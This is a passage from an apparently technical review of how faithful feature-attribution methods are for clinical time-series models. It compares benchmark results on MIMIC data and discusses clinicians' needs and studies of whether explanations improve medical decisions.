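Some disagreement would remain even with perfect replacement values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves this with a four-feature model. The model gives the original input a probability of 1, and replacing one feature at a time lowers this by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. The table compares three attributions, with figures rescaled to probabilities. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each attribution's top two features.

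| Scores for the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | **0** | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | **0.65** | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.70 | **0.95** |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between each feature's score and the actual effect of replacing that feature. The first attribution's scores match these effects exactly, so its infidelity is zero. But equally correct calculations on the same model show that its top two features alone support almost none of the prediction, and that removing its two lowest-ranked features damages the prediction more than removing its top two.

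Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight criteria in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what counts as a good response from the model, and how to combine the results. They distinguish three sources of conflict among the criteria: disagreement about what faithfulness means, disagreement about how to make that meaning precise, and error in measuring something already precise. They attribute most of the conflict to the second. An attribution does not come with a stated claim, so one reader may take it to predict the effect of changing each feature, and another to list features that are enough to produce the prediction.

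They therefore recommend choosing a criterion that suits the use and publishing it with a justification. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants. Suppose a short credit history and high card use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 each to credit history and card use, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and enquiries. Yet correcting an error in the card-use record would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either named reason. Someone checking a patient's record for a mistyped lactate value would likewise want to know how much a single correction changes the predicted risk.

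The framework covers only measures that compare altered inputs with the original. CPD falls outside it because most of its steps compare two altered records. AUP and AUR also fall outside it because they never run the model. AUP measures faithfulness only if the network uses the planted cells, so a conflict between CPD and AUP is more than a choice between two ways of defining faithfulness.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

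On synthetic data, a few extra runs of the model can often show whether the attribution, the network or the measure is responsible. The table gives invented results for records with an original probability of 0.90. The number of masked cells is the same in every column. "Redrawn" means replaced with new draws from the background noise. Masking random cells leaves the probability near 0.88.

| Planted cells redrawn | Planted cells set to zero | Attribution's top cells redrawn | Likely cause |
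|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.80 | The attribution misses cells that the network uses |
| 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.30 | The network relies on cells outside the planted signal |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.30 | Zeros resemble the predicted class, so a test with zeros is biased |

The first two columns test the network and the replacement value without using the attribution. The second row needs careful interpretation, because a network may use the planted cells and still predict as well without them if other cells carry the same information. Redrawing the background while keeping the planted signal would show whether those other cells affect the prediction. For Baer and colleagues' level shifts, one could move only the background from −0.31 to −0.57 and see whether the predicted class changes.

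Researchers can do only part of this with hospital records, which have no planted cells to mask. They can still include a random ranking, report predicted deaths and predicted survivals separately, and repeat the test with another replacement value. If a method's lead disappears when the replacement value changes, the lead was at least partly due to the measure. If the lead holds up in all three checks, the method has probably found cells that the network uses, though possibly not all of them.

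## Comparisons across clinical tasks and model types

Integrated gradients holds up better than most methods when applied beyond one mortality model to other clinical tasks and networks. It beat a random ranking in all nine combinations of task and network that Fan and colleagues tested. It also did so in all 30 combinations of task, network and database reported in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026).

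Results for learned masks and attention weights generalize much less well. In Yeo and colleagues' study, Dynamask can rank first or close to last, depending on the network and what replaces the masked readings. Most of the hospital results so far come from a one-layer GRU predicting deaths in MIMIC-III, so they are a poor guide to which of these methods would work best on another model.

### Three tasks and three networks in MIMIC-IV

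According to Fan and colleagues' overview, earlier clinical benchmarks did not vary both the task and the network. Meng and colleagues' MIMIC-IF covers a single task. Brankovic, Cook and colleagues (2024) cover several tasks and, in their title, call the most popular methods "untrustworthy but could be useful". BenchXAI, by Metsch and Hauschild, also covers several tasks and has public code, but does not compare every model on every task.

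Fan and colleagues used MIMIC-IV, which comes from the same Boston hospital as MIMIC-III. Their three networks predict death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The inputs are diagnosis codes and laboratory results with the time between them, rather than values on the usual hourly grid. The networks are a transformer; StageNet, a recurrent network that tracks the stage of a disease; and StageAttn, which adds an attention layer to StageNet.

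They explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples per task with six methods and a random ranking, and scored each method by

comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency)

For the patient in the earlier example, with a comprehensiveness of 0.18 and a sufficiency of 0.06, the score is 0.18 × (1 − 0.06) ≈ 0.17. Sufficiency this small hardly affects the score. Halving it to 0.03 would raise the score by only 3%, while halving comprehensiveness would halve the score.

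The table shows how often the method in each row beat the method in each column. Chefer's method needs attention layers, so it has six combinations instead of nine.

| | Chefer | Integrated gradients | Kernel SHAP | DeepLIFT | GIM | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chefer | – | 4/6 | 5/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 | 5/6 | 6/6 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/6 | – | 7/9 | 8/9 | 8/9 | 9/9 | 9/9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 1/6 | 2/9 | – | 6/9 | 6/9 | 7/9 | 9/9 |
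| DeepLIFT | 1/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | – | 4/9 | 5/9 | 6/9 |
| GIM | 0/6 | 1/9 | 3/9 | 5/9 | – | 5/9 | 7/9 |
| LIME | 1/6 | 0/9 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 | – | 6/9 |

Fan and colleagues report no confidence intervals or repeated training runs, so it is hard to tell which of these differences would recur if the experiment were repeated. Chefer's lead over integrated gradients could easily be chance, since a fair coin gives at least four heads in six throws about 34% of the time. LIME and DeepLIFT did not clearly beat a random ranking, since the coin gives at least six heads in nine throws about 25% of the time. Nine wins out of nine would have a 1 in 512 chance if the combinations were independent, but the true probability is higher because they share patients and networks.

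DeepLIFT beat the random ranking in all three tasks on StageNet, but on the networks with attention layers it did so in only three of the six combinations of task and network, and did worse than random in the other three. Fan and colleagues suspect that its layer-by-layer calculation does not handle well the self-repair that GIM is meant to correct for.

The transformer for length of stay, one of the nine models, predicted the right length for only 24% of samples, compared with 59% for StageNet and 58% for StageAttn. Chefer's method did badly in only one combination, which Fan and colleagues blame on this poor training. They may be right, but a faithful explanation should describe a bad model as accurately as a good one.

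The ketoacidosis results have a different weakness: almost nobody in the data has the condition. The transformer had an accuracy of 0.9968 and an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.094, so at most 0.34% of the test samples were positive. A random sample of 1,000 would contain at most 3.4 cases on average, so this part of the benchmark mainly tests explanations of why a patient does not have ketoacidosis.

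Fan and colleagues conclude that adding attention layers may be a practical way to make clinical models easier to interpret. StageAttn, which adds such a layer to StageNet, predicted about as well as StageNet on most measures. But the win counts compare methods on the same network, so they are evidence that Chefer's method works well where attention layers exist, not that a network with these layers is easier to explain than one without them.

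### The cost of explaining every patient

Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality dataset would take 300 hours with Kernel SHAP and 64 hours with LIME. They describe integrated gradients as 36% faster than LIME, and Chefer's method as about 15 times faster than integrated gradients. The last two rows of the table follow from these ratios.

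| Method | Hours for all patients | Seconds per patient |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 300 | 7.8 |
| LIME | 64 | 1.7 |
| Integrated gradients | about 41 | 1.1 |
| Chefer | about 3 | 0.07 |

Fan and colleagues call Kernel SHAP and LIME computationally infeasible for such data. This seems too strong for a single audit, since 300 hours is less than two weeks and several computers could share the work. Eight seconds would also be acceptable for one patient at the bedside. Computing time matters more when a hospital retrains its model often or updates every patient's explanation each hour. Fan and colleagues' better argument is that the extra computing time for these two methods brought no benefit, because integrated gradients was both faster and more faithful.

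Fitting a separate mask for each patient is also slow. Crabbé and van der Schaar reported that Dynamask took 3.58 seconds per patient. At that rate, processing the same population would take about 137 hours, although they used a different computer and different records.

### Thirty combinations without copied readings

Yeo and colleagues compared methods on 28,626 intensive-care episodes from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. Each episode covers 48 hours and up to 135 variables. The tasks are to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days.

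Their networks take as input either a list of measurements, each with its variable, value and time, or a grid that marks which cells are empty. A lactate result therefore appears only at the time it was measured, instead of being copied into the next twelve hours. This removes one of the main problems with masking the usual MIMIC-III grid.

The five networks represent the measurements differently:

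- The Discrete network is a transformer that sorts values into bins. A second version first learns to forecast the next two hours of readings.
- STraTS is a transformer that takes the raw values and times.
- HyMaTE also takes raw values, but combines transformer layers with layers that process the sequence in order.
- BAT works on the grid and applies attention along time and across variables.

All five models predict death about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87. They are much worse at predicting readmission, with AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.65.

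Yeo and colleagues' own method, TI-SAE, learns a dictionary of patterns from a trained network's internal values. Each pattern covers a few variables over limited periods. A second component then selects the patterns that preserve a patient's prediction when kept and weaken it when removed.

The main measure is comprehensiveness, averaged as the share of masked measurements rises to 50%. Masking replaces each measurement with the patient's nearest other reading of the same variable. Each figure in the table averages six results, from three tasks in each of two databases. TimeSHAP is a version of Kernel SHAP for sequences, and Cluster-TCAV scores groups of similar internal representations.

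| Method | Discrete | Discrete, pretrained | HyMaTE | BAT | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.037 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.031 | 0.067 |
| Attention weights | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | – | 0.016 |
| Cluster-TCAV | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.022 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 0.032 |
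| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| FIT | 0.011 | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.012 | 0.021 |
| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
| Random | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

TI-SAE leads on four of the five networks. Its selection component is trained to optimize something close to comprehensiveness, which gives it the same kind of advantage that Dynamask had in its own hospital test. Temporal saliency rescaling beats integrated gradients in 25 of the 30 individual combinations, usually by a small margin, and ties in one.

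Unlike Fan and colleagues, Yeo and colleagues report uncertainty. They resampled the patients 2,000 times, and the standard deviations for this table are at most 0.004. These measure how much the averages depend on the choice of patients, but not how much a result would change if someone retrained the same network from a different random start.

The average reported for Dynamask on STraTS, 0.034, does not match the study's detailed results. The six detailed values are 0.033 and 0.204 for mortality in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV, 0.048 and 0.051 for length of stay, and 0.085 and 0.116 for readmission. They average 0.090, which would put Dynamask first on this network. The Dynamask average for BAT has a smaller mismatch (0.019 instead of 0.028), while the averages for integrated gradients and temporal saliency rescaling on STraTS agree with the detailed results. The study does not explain the mismatches,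 so Dynamask's rank on STraTS remains uncertain.

Other low scores may reflect the difficulty of adapting the methods. FIT and WinIT normally need a generator to supply missing values, but Yeo and colleagues used a version that deletes measurements instead because it gave better results. They also tried Extrmask, TimeX and TimeX++, but all three performed close to random, and they left them out because they did not trust their own adaptations. This decision is sensible, but the study therefore provides little evidence about Extrmask, which did best in several tests on the filled-in MIMIC-III grid.

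### The replacement value changes the winner again

Yeo and colleagues repeated the test with two other ways to mask a measurement. One replaces it with the variable's median in the training data, and the other deletes it, as if nobody had taken it. The table shows the method with the best published average for each network.

| Network | Nearest other reading | Training median | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
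| Discrete | TI-SAE, 0.086 | Integrated gradients, 0.100 | TI-SAE, 0.197 |
| Discrete, pretrained | TI-SAE, 0.076 | Integrated gradients, 0.086 | TI-SAE, 0.071 |
| HyMaTE | TI-SAE, 0.097 | TI-SAE, 0.099 | Attention weights, 0.143 |
| BAT | TI-SAE, 0.043 | Temporal saliency rescaling, 0.071 | Temporal saliency rescaling, 0.100 |
| STraTS | Temporal saliency rescaling, 0.071 | Integrated gradients, 0.106 | Dynamask, 0.252 |

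When medians replace the masked values, integrated gradients leads on three networks and TI-SAE leads on one, by 0.001. Yeo and colleagues tried two baselines for integrated gradients and chose the median because it gave better faithfulness scores. This test therefore uses the same reference values as integrated gradients, much as the MIMIC-III tests used zeros for both the baseline and the replacements.

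Yeo and colleagues prefer to replace masked values with the nearest reading because this keeps the record realistic. However, this replacement often changes very little, as did the patient's average in the MIMIC-III tests. On the Discrete network, replacing random measurements with the nearest reading changes the prediction by 0.002, compared with 0.022 for the median.

Deletion tests whether the model depends on a measurement having been taken at all. On STraTS, deleting the measurements that Dynamask selects has two and a half times the effect of deleting those that any other method selects. Dynamask fits its masks separately for each kind of replacement, so it can search directly for the measurements whose absence matters most. This search helps less on BAT, where Dynamask scores 0.043 with deletion, compared with 0.091 for integrated gradients.

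### Small changes to the network

Two of the five networks have the same architecture and differ only in pretraining. When the masking test replaces values with the nearest readings, pretraining lowers the score from 0.053 to 0.019 for attention weights but only from 0.060 to 0.051 for integrated gradients. Both networks predict death in MIMIC-III with an AUROC of 0.861. A developer could therefore retrain a model, see no loss of accuracy, and not notice that its attention weights had become a much worse explanation.

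Changing a single operation can have the opposite effect. STraTS averages the input and output of each layer, which tends to make its internal representations of different measurements alike. Yeo and colleagues replaced the averaging with the more common method of adding the two and rescaling the result, then repeated the mortality test on MIMIC-III.

| Method | Original STraTS | Modified STraTS |
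|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.064 | 0.048 |
| Temporal saliency rescaling | 0.061 | 0.050 |
| Dynamask | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| WinIT | 0.025 | 0.026 |
| TI-SAE | 0.015 | 0.044 |
| Attention weights | 0.010 | 0.046 |

Attention weights do little better than chance on the original network, where integrated gradients performs six times as well, but the two methods perform almost equally well on the modified network.

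The ranking of explanation methods can change on new patients even when the network stays the same. Yeo and colleagues trained the Discrete network on MIMIC-III and applied it without retraining to MIMIC-IV patients from 2014 onwards, none of whom were among the training patients. It predicted death as well as before. The score for attention weights barely changed, from 0.100 to 0.097, but the score for integrated gradients fell from 0.086 to 0.045. Each score comes from 500 patients. Both groups come from the same hospital, so the ranking might change further at another hospital.

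### A prediction every five minutes

Most of these models make one prediction per patient, but a hospital alarm system must keep updating its prediction. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, applied 14 methods to a model that warns of circulatory failure within the next 12 hours. They define circulatory failure as a lactate above 2 together with either low blood pressure or the use of a drug that supports blood pressure.

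The data come from HiRID, a Swiss intensive-care database. A seven-day stay has 2,016 five-minute steps and 231 features, or 465,696 cells, about 300 times as many as in the usual MIMIC-III grid. Masking one cell at a time would take 465,696 model runs for a single patient.

The researcher also has to choose which prediction to explain. Each of the 2,016 predictions can have its own saliency map, so one patient could have about 939 million scores for the failure class alone. Yadav and Subbian compared the maps for two neighbouring steps, five minutes apart, in each of two patients. They found that gradient, occlusion and related methods gave very different maps for the two steps, and they regard this as a failure because a patient's condition should hardly change in five minutes.

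A sudden change in the map may still be correct, because a new lactate result can arrive within those five minutes and lactate is part of the definition of circulatory failure. To tell whether the map or the model is unstable, we would need to check how much the prediction changed between the two steps and whether masking the newly highlighted cells affected it.

Another problem is how to combine the maps. One could average them over an hour, take the highest score for each cell, or use only the map from the moment of the alarm. Suppose a blood pressure reading at noon scores 0.6 for the prediction at noon and 0.1 for each of the next five predictions. Its average is 0.18, its maximum is 0.6, and its score in the last map is 0.1. Yadav and Subbian find no established way to choose, although the choice could determine whether a doctor sees an early warning sign.

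They also object that gradient methods assign nearly all the importance to the current step. Like the last-twelve-hours result for mortality, this may accurately describe a model that relies mainly on the latest readings. Their complaint that occlusion methods assign importance to readings from after the prediction is more worrying, because they designed the network so that later readings could not influence earlier predictions. If replacing a later reading changes an earlier prediction, the network is using future data and the explanation has revealed a serious fault. Otherwise, the software calculated the scores incorrectly.

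Yadav and Subbian then compared how smoothly the scores changed over time. FIT's scores jumped from step to step, and RETAIN highlighted nearly everything once the failure had begun. Dynamask and Extrmask gave smoother maps with higher scores shortly before the failure, so Yadav and Subbian recommend learned masks. But Dynamask can include a penalty for jumps during training, so a smooth map may reflect the penalty rather than the model. The mask methods also produced one map for the whole stay, while most of the other methods produced one for each prediction, so the comparison is partly between explanations of different things.

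The study relies on visual inspection of two patients' maps and includes no masking test, so it is weak evidence that learned masks are more faithful. It is still useful as a list of problems that a single prediction per patient would hide.

### Explaining a change in risk

Explaining why a monitoring model's predicted risk changed between two moments can avoid some of these choices. *Delta-XAI* (Kim et al., 2026) adapts 14 existing methods with wrapper code that lets each one explain a change in the prediction instead of a single prediction. The paper reports that integrated gradients, adapted in this way, can outperform more recent methods. It also introduces SWING, which extends integrated gradients by including earlier observations in the path between the baseline and the record.

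This is close to what FIT measures. Using the same target for FIT and integrated gradients removes one reason they disagree on the State data.

*DeltaSHAP* (2025) adapts Shapley values to changes in risk, using only combinations of features that staff observed. It reports 62% better explanation quality and 33% less computing time than the best existing methods on decompensation in MIMIC-III, a task in which the model repeatedly predicts whether a patient is about to die. It also introduces new measures of faithfulness for these predictions, so the 62% is not comparable with the CPD or comprehensiveness results for mortality.

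### Uncertain masks and irregular records

Fitting a mask involves chance, so a single mask can look more definite than it is. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Monte Carlo ExtremalMask*, estimate this uncertainty by producing many masks for the same patient with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network on each run. They then look for cells with high scores and low uncertainty. For example, a lactate reading that scores 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 in three runs would be a safer choice than one that scores 1.0, 0.2 and 0.9.

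The random runs gave inconsistent masks, so Yadav and Subbian added training terms that make the scores more definite and reduce their variance. Because training then rewards low variance, a cell can have low uncertainty even if the evidence for it is weak. Refitting the masks from different starting points, or retraining the model, would be an independent check. The method also measures only whether masks agree with each other, and several masks can agree on the wrong cells.

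In *Contimask*, Moebus, Braun and Holz (2025) study measurements taken at irregular times, as is normal in hospital records. They adapted masking methods from regular grids to continuous time and found that some still apply under certain conditions. However, the usual replacements change a measurement's value but not its timing. A model that has learned that an unusual laboratory test at 3 a.m. signals higher risk would still receive the information that someone ordered the test.

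Their method, ContiMask, can also treat part of the record as unobserved. Removing a measurement is all-or-nothing, so there is no gradient to follow. ContiMask instead uses neuroevolution, which tries many candidate masks, keeps the best and varies them. On a sepsis task with 90% of the data missing, it detected how differences in record structure can bias a model. This fits Yeo and colleagues' finding that the ranking of methods changes when the test deletes measurements instead of changing their values.

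### Why some rankings reverse

Integrated gradients did well in these studies but had near-zero comprehensiveness in Enguehard's mortality test. The cancelling effects that Jang and colleagues describe probably do not fully explain this difference, because Yeo and colleagues also ranked measurements by the size of their scores and masked them together, and integrated gradients still did much better than chance.

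Two differences in the data and training may help explain the gap. Yeo and colleagues' records contain no copied laboratory results, so masking a measurement removes more information. They also gave the rarer outcome, death, extra weight in training, which should produce more predictions of death and fewer very confident predictions of survival, which masking hardly changes. Training the usual GRU network with and without this weighting would show how much the weighting matters.

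WinIT's results also reverse between studies. It clearly beat integrated gradients in Leung and colleagues' mortality tests but lost to it in 27 of Yeo and colleagues' 30 combinations. Leung and colleagues ran WinIT with a generator and used a test that favours methods highlighting early hours. Yeo and colleagues did neither, so the two studies tested different versions of WinIT in different ways.

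Attention performs well in Fan and colleagues' study but unevenly in Yeo and colleagues', where attention weights beat integrated gradients in seven of 24 combinations, five of them on HyMaTE. The most likely reason is that Fan and colleagues used Chefer's method, which combines attention with gradients, while Yeo and colleagues used attention alone. A network can attend to a measurement without relying on it. In *Early Sepsis Detection Using Heterogeneous Structured ICU Data with Explainable Deep Learning*, attention sometimes favoured vital signs that staff record often, while SHAP gave more importance to laboratory results with a stronger direct influence on the prediction.

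Dynamask's results are the hardest to explain. STraTS and HyMaTE both take raw values, while the Discrete network's bins force the program to approximate small changes. This could explain why Dynamask works better on STraTS, but not why it scores only 0.012 on HyMaTE with nearest readings. Its scores on STraTS also range from 0.033 to 0.204 for the same mortality task in two databases from the same hospital. Refitting the masks several times on both databases would show whether this difference comes from the networks or from the fitting.

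## Evidence from medical knowledge and from clinicians

Papers that introduce a scoring method often end by showing that its top-ranked features make medical sense. This is weak evidence that the scores are faithful to the model, because a method that misdescribes the model can also produce medically sensible rankings. There is little evidence so far that such explanations improve clinicians' decisions. In three controlled studies, adding a list of important features or a heat map to an AI system's advice made little measurable difference.

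### Two sensible answers to the same question

Enguehard averaged Extrmask's scores over time and across all the patients his mortality model predicted would die. The features with the highest averages were the anion gap (a measure of acid build-up in the blood), bicarbonate, platelet count, systolic blood pressure and breathing rate. He cites studies on the importance of bicarbonate, platelets and systolic pressure, and one describing breathing rate as a neglected predictor of serious events. He acknowledges that studies of the anion gap have conflicting results.

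Jang and colleagues looked at individual patients instead. TIMING gave lactate the highest scores in two patients who died, whose predicted probabilities were 0.625 and 0.898. The researchers cite evidence that high lactate is strongly linked to death.

Lactate is not among Enguehard's top five, yet both results look reasonable to a doctor. Doctors usually calculate the anion gap as sodium minus chloride minus bicarbonate. A build-up of lactic acid tends to raise the gap and lower bicarbonate, so all three measurements can reflect the same illness. One network may rely on lactate and another on bicarbonate, or one of the attributions may be wrong, and a doctor can't tell which from medical knowledge.

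The check is also easy to pass by chance. Hospitals measure these features because they help show how ill a patient is, so most of them probably have some published link to death. If 25 of the 31 features have such a link, five features picked at random would include at least four of them 76% of the time. Enguehard found clear support for four.

The check is even easier to pass when researchers look for studies after seeing the result. For two patients who the model correctly predicted would survive, Jang and colleagues point to lower blood pressure and a low urea-to-creatinine ratio. One of their sources on the ratio studied dialysis patients. A trial they cite on blood pressure compared treatment targets for people with chronically high blood pressure, whereas low pressure in intensive care is often a sign of shock. If the map had shown low pressure raising the risk, studies of shock would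 have supported that result equally well.

Enguehard's averages have narrow confidence intervals because he had many patients, but the scores vary widely between patients. He suggests that systolic pressure may matter only when it is outside the normal range. An average that agrees with the literature is therefore little help in judging the map for a particular patient.

### Testing the model and the method together

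How sensible an importance map looks depends on both what the model learned and how accurately the method describes it. A method that just highlighted the most abnormal readings would look good to a doctor regardless of which readings the model used.

Some methods tend to give abnormal readings higher scores. Integrated gradients, TIMING, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT all multiply a rate of change by the cell's distance from a baseline, so a very high lactate can score highly even when the rate of change is modest. Jang and colleagues compared methods on the patient with a predicted probability of 0.625 and found that these four highlighted lactate, while the unsigned methods did not clearly do so. They take this as a sign that unsigned methods are worse at explaining the model. But the four methods are built so similarly that their agreement adds little evidence. A more informative test would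 be to replace the patient's whole lactate column with normal values and see whether the predicted probability falls.

*Machine Learning-Augmented Triage for Sepsis* (2025) makes the same argument for a mortality model for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. SHAP ranked the ratio of two blood proteins first and the qSOFA score second, and the paper treats these features' agreement with established markers as support for the model's clinical validity. But qSOFA is a bedside score that doctors already use to identify high-risk patients, so some agreement with medical practice was built into the inputs.

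In a fairer test, researchers would draw patients at random, including some for whom the model was wrong, and fix the number of top features to examine before anyone saw a map. Doctors would also write down beforehand which features they expected to raise or lower each patient's risk, and which should not matter. They would then rate the maps without knowing which method produced them. The comparison would include a random ranking and a ranking by distance from the average, which doesn't use the model. If a method does no better than the distance ranking, its medical plausibility may come entirely from highlighting abnormal readings.

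This would still test the model and the method together. To separate them, researchers could train a second network on records in which they had shuffled the lactate values among patients. The shuffled values would not help predict death, so the network should not learn to use them. Researchers could check this by changing a patient's lactate and seeing whether the prediction changes. If it doesn't, a method that still highlights a lactate of 8 is wrong, even if its map looks sensible.

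### What a high score leaves open

A doctor could easily take a highly ranked reading as something to treat. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) warns that clinicians may wrongly interpret explanations as causal. For example, doctors give the highest doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, to the sickest patients, so a model may learn to associate a high dose with death. The attribution would correctly show that the dose raised the predicted risk, but stopping the drug could kill the patient.

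*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a 2026 review of models for sepsis in intensive care, found model explanations in 64 studies. The top features were often plausible, but most explanations described the model in general rather than one patient's prediction, and few studies showed how the explanations would change care. The review cautions that lactate, vasopressor dose and mechanical ventilation may reflect how ill patients are, how they respond to treatment or why doctors chose to treat them.

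The usual MIMIC-III grid contains no drug doses, so a systolic pressure of 120 is the same input whether the patient maintains it unaided or only with a large dose of vasopressor. An attribution might show this reading lowering the predicted risk in both cases. A doctor at the bedside can see the infusion and discount the score, but someone reading only the attribution map wouldn't know about the infusion.

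A high score also doesn't show whether the model responded to a test result or to the decision to order the test. Running the model again with the result changed, and then with the measurement deleted, can help distinguish the two. Suppose the predicted risk is 0.70 and a lactate of 5, measured at 3 a.m., has the highest score. If changing the result to 1 lowers the risk to 0.66, but deleting the measurement lowers it to 0.45, the model is responding mainly to the fact that the test was done. This check needs a model that accepts missing measurements, and the deletion must also remove any copies carried forward into later hours.

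### What clinicians say they need

A year before the FIT paper, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) interviewed six intensive-care and four emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto for *What Clinicians Want*. They asked the intensive-care clinicians to imagine an alarm warning of an imminent cardiac arrest that they had not suspected. The clinicians wanted to know which features drove the prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted to know how certain the model was and what change in the patient's state had prompted the prediction. FIT addresses this last request by scoring readings by the latest shift in the prediction.

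Some of clinicians' other needs are unrelated to faithfulness. Highlighting a patient's age may be correct but useless if doctors would act the same way for a patient of any age. An alert is also unhelpful if the patient is already on the way to surgery for the problem. Clinicians who had to act quickly were not drawn to examples of similar past patients, though these might help with a difficult diagnosis.

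Tonekaboni and colleagues propose judging explanations by whether they suit the task, lead to action and are consistent. An explanation is consistent, in their sense, if it changes when the prediction changes but not because of variations in the model's design. Consistency can conflict with faithfulness, since two equally accurate networks may rely on different features. A doctor might lose trust in explanations that changed after a software update, even if both versions were correct.

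The ten participants were volunteers discussing an imaginary tool, and most knew something about machine learning. Later interview studies also tend to be small. *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024) invited seven intensive-care doctors and nurses in Bristol to group interviews, but recruited no consultants because of staffing problems.

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), staff who treat heart disease wanted SHAP charts to include normal ranges and show more of how readings changed over time. They liked SHAP partly because its explanations matched their expectations. One clinician said of the top-ranked blood marker, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." This kind of approval measures whether an explanation is plausible to clinicians, not whether it is faithful to the model.

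*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a 2026 review of hospital staff's views, found two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output but not the model. "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works," one junior doctor said. Participants in other studies worried that inexperienced staff would follow recommendations automatically. A short list of features, shown with normal ranges, recent trends and the model's uncertainty, seems to fit these clinicians' requests better than a grid of 1,536 scores.

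### Do explanations improve decisions?

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) ran the controlled study closest to the usual hospital data, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and vasopressors for sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Each doctor saw 16 cases from a pool of 24, with either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI system's recommended doses, or the AI's doses and a list of important features.

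In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues randomised 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing failure. Three of the predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a systematically biased one.

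The 2026 review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a third study, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first without AI, then with AI predictions, and finally with both predictions and SmoothGrad maps.

| Study | Measure | AI advice alone | AI advice with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagendran and colleagues | Shift in fluid dose, ml per hour | 90 | 85 |
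| Nagendran and colleagues | Shift in vasopressor dose, micrograms per kg per minute | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, ordinary model | Change from 73.0% accuracy, percentage points | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Jabbour and colleagues, biased model | Change from 73.0% accuracy, percentage points | −11.3 | −9.1 |
| Neurosurgeons | Accuracy (82.5% without AI) | 87.7% | 88.5% |

Nagendran and colleagues measured how far doctors moved from the doses chosen without advice, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients. Their result therefore concerns influence, not the quality of care, and it can't rule out that explanations help doctors tell good advice from bad. Suppose half of an AI system's advice is good, and doctors follow 60% of all advice when they see no explanation. If explanations led them to follow 80% of the good advice and 40% of the bad, they would still follow 60% overall.

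On a scale from 1 to 5, the doctors rated the explanations' usefulness low, with averages of 2.2 for trainees and 2.0 for senior doctors. These ratings did not correlate with how closely doctors followed the advice that came with explanations, so Nagendran and colleagues question the use of self-reports to evaluate explanations. Several doctors commented that the listed features seemed physiologically implausible. The explanations may have been wrong, or they may have correctly described a system that had learned unfamiliar patterns.

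Jabbour and colleagues tested more directly whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps showed that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Clinicians who saw the maps still did worse than they had without AI. The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the maps recovered an estimated 2.3 of those points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The maps may have done slight harm, had no effect, or recovered more than half of the loss, but they probably did not recover all of it.

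This result transfers only partly to hourly records. A heat map on an X-ray highlights an area, and the viewer has to work out that bone density matters there, whereas an explanation of a patient's record could name age or lactate. But Nagendran and colleagues describe an earlier study of a tool for choosing psychiatric medication, where explanations also failed to protect doctors from deliberately poor recommendations. Naming the feature helps clinicians notice a fault and recognise it as one, but does not help them then discount the prediction.

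The neurosurgeons always saw the maps last, so any benefit from practice would have made the maps seem more helpful than they were. Even so, the gain of 0.8 percentage points was not statistically significant.

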